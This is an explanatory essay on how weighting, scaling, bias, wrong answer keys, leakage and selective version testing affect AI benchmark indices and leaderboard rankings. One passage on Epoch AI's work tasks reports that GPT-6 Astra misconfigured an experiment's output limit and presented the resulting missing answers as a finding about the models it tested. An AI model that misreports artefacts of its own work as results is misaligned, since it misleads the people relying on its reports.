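| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | under 0.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.10 |
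| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | needs a different calculation |

Without AA-Briefcase, the standard error of the index is at most about 1.5 points, so a 95% interval could extend up to 3 points in each direction. Nearly all of that error comes from the four coding and science tests, which have only 308 tasks in total. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, so its score is precise, but that doesn't reduce the error from the smaller tests.

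AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, also shows how scaling affects the index. Its results are Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis converts them to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model that gains 100 Elo points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons with a previously equal rival under the usual Elo formula, gains 5 percentage points on this evaluation. Because the evaluation has an official weight of 15%, the model gains 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double both gains, even with the same weight.

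The list of evaluations also changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because leading models were scoring near its ceiling, added harder office tasks and gave more weight to hidden test sets. After a further update, Claude Opus 5 scored 51, down from 63 in August. Scores from different versions of the index therefore can't show whether models are improving.

Epoch AI avoids explicit weights in its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

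$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its index score), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores.

The slopes act as hidden weights. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. If scores on both scatter equally around the curve, a result near 50% on ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as one on WeirdML, because the weight is proportional to the square of the slope.

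Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores it fixes at 130 and 150 to define the scale. It estimates how widely scores scatter around the curve for each benchmark, but not separately for each model, so a model with unusually uneven results doesn't get a wider interval for that reason.

### How reweighting reverses two models

Suppose that two models have taken a mathematics test and a coding test, each with so many items that chance is negligible.

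| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Index with equal weights | Index with 75% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

Model A leads whenever mathematics has more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%. Further testing can't settle which model is better overall, because the answer depends on how much a reader cares about each subject. Reweighting can reverse the order unless one model is at least as good on every test.

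In 2026, the order of two leading models depended on which benchmarks were used. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. The two models tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index that September.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a bootstrap for single-subject scores that resamples each model's benchmark results within the subject, and a model needs only two results to get a score. With two results, a quarter of the resamples contain only the lower one and a quarter only the higher one, so the interval runs roughly from one to the other. The range between two independent draws contains the population median only half the time. Uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulty widens the interval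 somewhat, but a 90% label would still overstate the coverage for a model with so few results.

### When a lead depends on a few tasks

A model can have the highest average because it does slightly better on most tasks or because it does much better on one. YongKyung Oh, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the difference in *Position*. Oh took ten public leaderboards, in fields from language models to weather-style forecasting of time series, and compared the top models on each in pairs, using up to 20 models. The model with the better average had to pass three checks:

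- **Effect size.** Its mean lead across tasks must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks.
- **Share of tasks won.** It must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Breakdown point.** Reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of the tasks, starting with those that favour it most.

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one of ten datasets and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.3 points higher, but A fails every check. Its effect size is 0.07, it wins on 10% of the datasets, and removing the dataset it wins puts B ahead.

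Oh found that the leader failed at least one check in 891 of 1,702 comparisons across the ten leaderboards, or 52%. The rate was lower for language models, at 39% on a version of MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, the two leaderboards closest to the ones discussed here. The highest rate was 75%, for time-series forecasts scored by squared error. It fell to 62% when Oh scored the same forecasts by absolute error, which gives less influence to a dataset with a few very large misses.

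#### Are the thresholds too strict?

Oh argues that the thresholds are lenient, since earlier work recommended requiring a 75% chance of winning before calling one method better. On the MMLU leaderboard, the failure rate stayed above 30% when Oh relaxed any one of the thresholds.

The breakdown check is stricter than it looks. If the leads on individual tasks follow a bell curve, a model needs an effect size of about 0.35 to keep its lead without its best 20% of tasks, but only about 0.25 to win 60% of the tasks. The official effect-size threshold of 0.2 therefore rarely changes the outcome. The breakdown check had the highest failure rate of the three checks on eight of the ten leaderboards.

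A lead can also fail the checks and still be statistically significant. An effect size of 0.3 over MMLU's 57 subjects is $0.3 \times \sqrt{57}$, or about 2.3, standard errors from zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level. But removing the best sixth of the subjects would reverse the lead. When Oh ran a standard significance test on every pair, 75% of the differences on the MMLU leaderboard were significant. Since 39% of the pairs there failed a check, at least 14% had a significant difference and failed a check.

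The reverse is common on leaderboards with few datasets. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three checks, but only 9% of the differences were significant. So at least 45% of the pairs had a lead that looked consistent but might have been luck. The checks describe how broad a lead is, but they don't replace a standard error.

#### Do more tasks help?

To test whether the failures came from having too few tasks, Oh repeated the MMLU analysis with random subsets of the subjects. The failure rates were about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, and Oh concluded that adding similar tasks doesn't make a ranking stable.

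The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. All three checks measure proportions or ratios that don't shrink or grow systematically with the number of tasks. If a model wins 55% of subjects in the long run, it will fail the 60% check more reliably as subjects are added. The standard error of the average gap, however, is nearly three times smaller with 57 independent subjects than with seven. Adding tasks therefore makes it clearer which model has the higher average, but doesn't make that model's lead broader.

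### A model's rank on a task nobody has tried

A buyer who needs a model for one task may care less about the average than about where the model would rank on that task. Neuhof and Benjamini compute an interval for that rank from the model's rank intervals on existing tasks. They sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately and cut off a fixed share of each list.

With 19 tasks and a 10% allowance for differences between tasks, the interval runs from the lowest of the tasks' lower ends to the highest of their upper ends. If a twentieth task comes from the same source as the others, its lower end is equally likely to fall in any position among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest, and its upper end has the same chance of being the highest. If each task's own interval has a 5% chance of error, the total allowance is 15%, and the interval contains the model's rank on the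 new task at least 85% of the time.

Adding tasks doesn't narrow this interval, because it measures how much a model's rank varies from task to task. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, its width stayed about the same as the number of tasks grew. A confidence interval for the model's average would narrow as tasks were added.

The method needs many tasks to give a strong guarantee. With $N$ tasks, the allowance for differences between tasks must be at least $2/(N+1)$, so a 95% interval needs at least 40 tasks. For an index with nine evaluations, like Artificial Analysis's, the guarantee is below 80%. Neuhof and Benjamini's main example ranks 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets. They allowed 50% for differences between datasets and 5% for errors within them, so the guarantee is only 45%. The intervals would be much wider at the conventional 95%.

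The guarantee also depends on the new task coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Publishers choose benchmarks deliberately rather than at random, and they replace the ones that leading models have mastered, so next year's tests will be harder than this year's. A company's own work can differ even more from the old tasks, since many benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models performed on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. Staff graded the outputs by the standards they apply to colleagues, and each score is the share of those standards that the output met. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra was two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

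Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on work tasks. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

These tasks come from one research organisation and people graded them by hand, so the 17-point gap is itself uncertain. The gap also doesn't mean that Fable can replace more staff, because Hong and colleagues point out that an employee's work at 65% would be rejected or sent back for revision. But a reader who used the tie on the index to predict performance on this kind of work would have been badly wrong, and a narrower interval around either index score would not have helped.

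### How bias defeats an interval

Some errors push a score in the same direction every time. Statisticians call such an error a *bias*. If a test has a bias of $B$, the typical total error is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + B^2}$$

Adding items to a test reduces sampling error but not bias. If the test is biased, the confidence interval therefore becomes more misleading as the test grows. For example, if a model's true success rate is 80% but something in the test lowers its expected score by 3 points, adding items narrows the interval around 77%.

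| Items | Standard error (points) | How often the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | almost never |

An interval based on 100 items is wide enough to hide bias in the score, and increasing the number of items to 10,000 narrows the interval to less than two points without correcting the bias. Publishing intervals can therefore give readers false confidence if the publisher hasn't also looked for bias.

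A bias damages a ranking when it lowers some competitors' scores more than others'. If it takes 3 points off every model, the order stays the same.

### Counting rules in the journal impact factor

The journal impact factor (JIF) counts citations to editorials and letters but leaves those items out of the number of papers it divides by. Suppose a journal has 100 articles with 300 citations, and its editorials have another 60. Its JIF is 3.6, although its articles average 3.0. If it published ten times as much of everything, the standard error would shrink but the extra 0.6 would remain. A journal without editorials doesn't have its JIF raised this way, so the error affects the ranking.

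How a journal's items are classified can affect its JIF more than any sampling error. In 2006 the editors of *PLoS Medicine* wrote that their journal's first JIF could be anywhere from under 3 to about 11, depending on which types of article Thomson Scientific, then the publisher of the figures, decided to count.

The two-year window causes a different problem. Suppose a journal's papers typically receive one citation in the year after publication and three in the year after that. If the journal publishes 100 papers every year, its JIF is 2.0. If it doubles its output to 200 in the second year, a larger share of its papers are too young to have many citations, and the JIF drops to 500/300, or about 1.7, even though each paper is cited as often as before. Journals in slow-moving fields such as mathematics are at a disadvantage every year, because many of their citations come after the window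 has closed.

Whether these are errors depends on what the figure is for. The figure of 3.6 is correct as a count made by Clarivate's rules, but biased as an estimate of how often researchers cite the journal's articles.

Clarivate removed one bias in its 2025 release by excluding citations to and from retracted papers. The papers themselves stay in the denominator, so a journal can't improve its average by retracting a paper that nobody cited. Clarivate said the change affected about 1% of journals. Citations to faulty papers that haven't been retracted still count, and comparisons with earlier years are now less reliable for the affected journals.

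### Wrong answer keys and test settings

Benchmarks have counting errors too, because some of the answers in their answer keys are wrong. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%, and a weaker model that has memorised the key could score higher. At the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close together, a few such errors can determine the order.

Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In the virology section, 57% of the questions they checked had one. That may help explain why the 15 models in the earlier analysis of MMLU were almost impossible to tell apart in that subject.

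In a 2025 Stanford study, Truong and colleagues looked for questions with suspicious patterns of results, such as those that strong models tend to miss and weak ones get right, and had experts review them. When they corrected the flawed questions on one test, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. An interval computed from the original answers would have measured how much DeepSeek-R1's score might vary on more questions with the same share of mistakes.

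The software around a test can cause larger errors. In one of Epoch AI's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low. According to Hong and colleagues, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. If a model would otherwise score 80%, losing 22% of its answers at random would reduce its score to 62.4%. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval would be 61.5% to 63.3%, which excludes 80%.

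Public testers have to make the same kind of decision. Artificial Analysis normally limits models that don't reason step by step to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, and gives reasoning models the maximum their developers allow. It publishes these settings and uses the same prompting strategy for every model, so readers can at least judge the effect of those choices. Epoch AI notes that many testers don't report their prompts or temperatures, which makes it hard to find out why two testers published different scores for the same model.

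### Leaked questions and selected versions

Leakage raises scores by different amounts for different models, so it can change their order. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, extended GDPval, a public test of professional work, with tasks of its own. Mercor lists both scores for five models:

| Model | Public version | Mercor's version | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
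| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last to first. The other four may have learned from the public tasks, but Mercor's tasks may also be harder, or of a kind that suits Fable. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are needed.

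Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and argued that such private testing gives large companies an unfair advantage.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce that excess, but they would narrow the interval at the same rate. The 95% interval around the winner's rating contains the true value only if none of the 27 versions was lucky enough to exceed its own upper margin, and the chance of that is

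$$0.975^{27} \approx 0.50$$

So the interval is right about half the time, however many people vote.

Arena replied that any developer could test versions in advance. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation treated the versions as equally good, when a developer who picks the highest-rated version is often picking a better model. The second objection is fair, and how much it matters depends on how much the versions really differ. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the standard error, the winner's rating would be about 28 points above the average version's true rating, with half of that gap due to real quality and half to luck.

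Arena could remove the luck by discarding the private votes and rating the chosen version only on new ones. The developer would keep any gain from choosing a better model, and the ordinary confidence interval would be valid for that version again.
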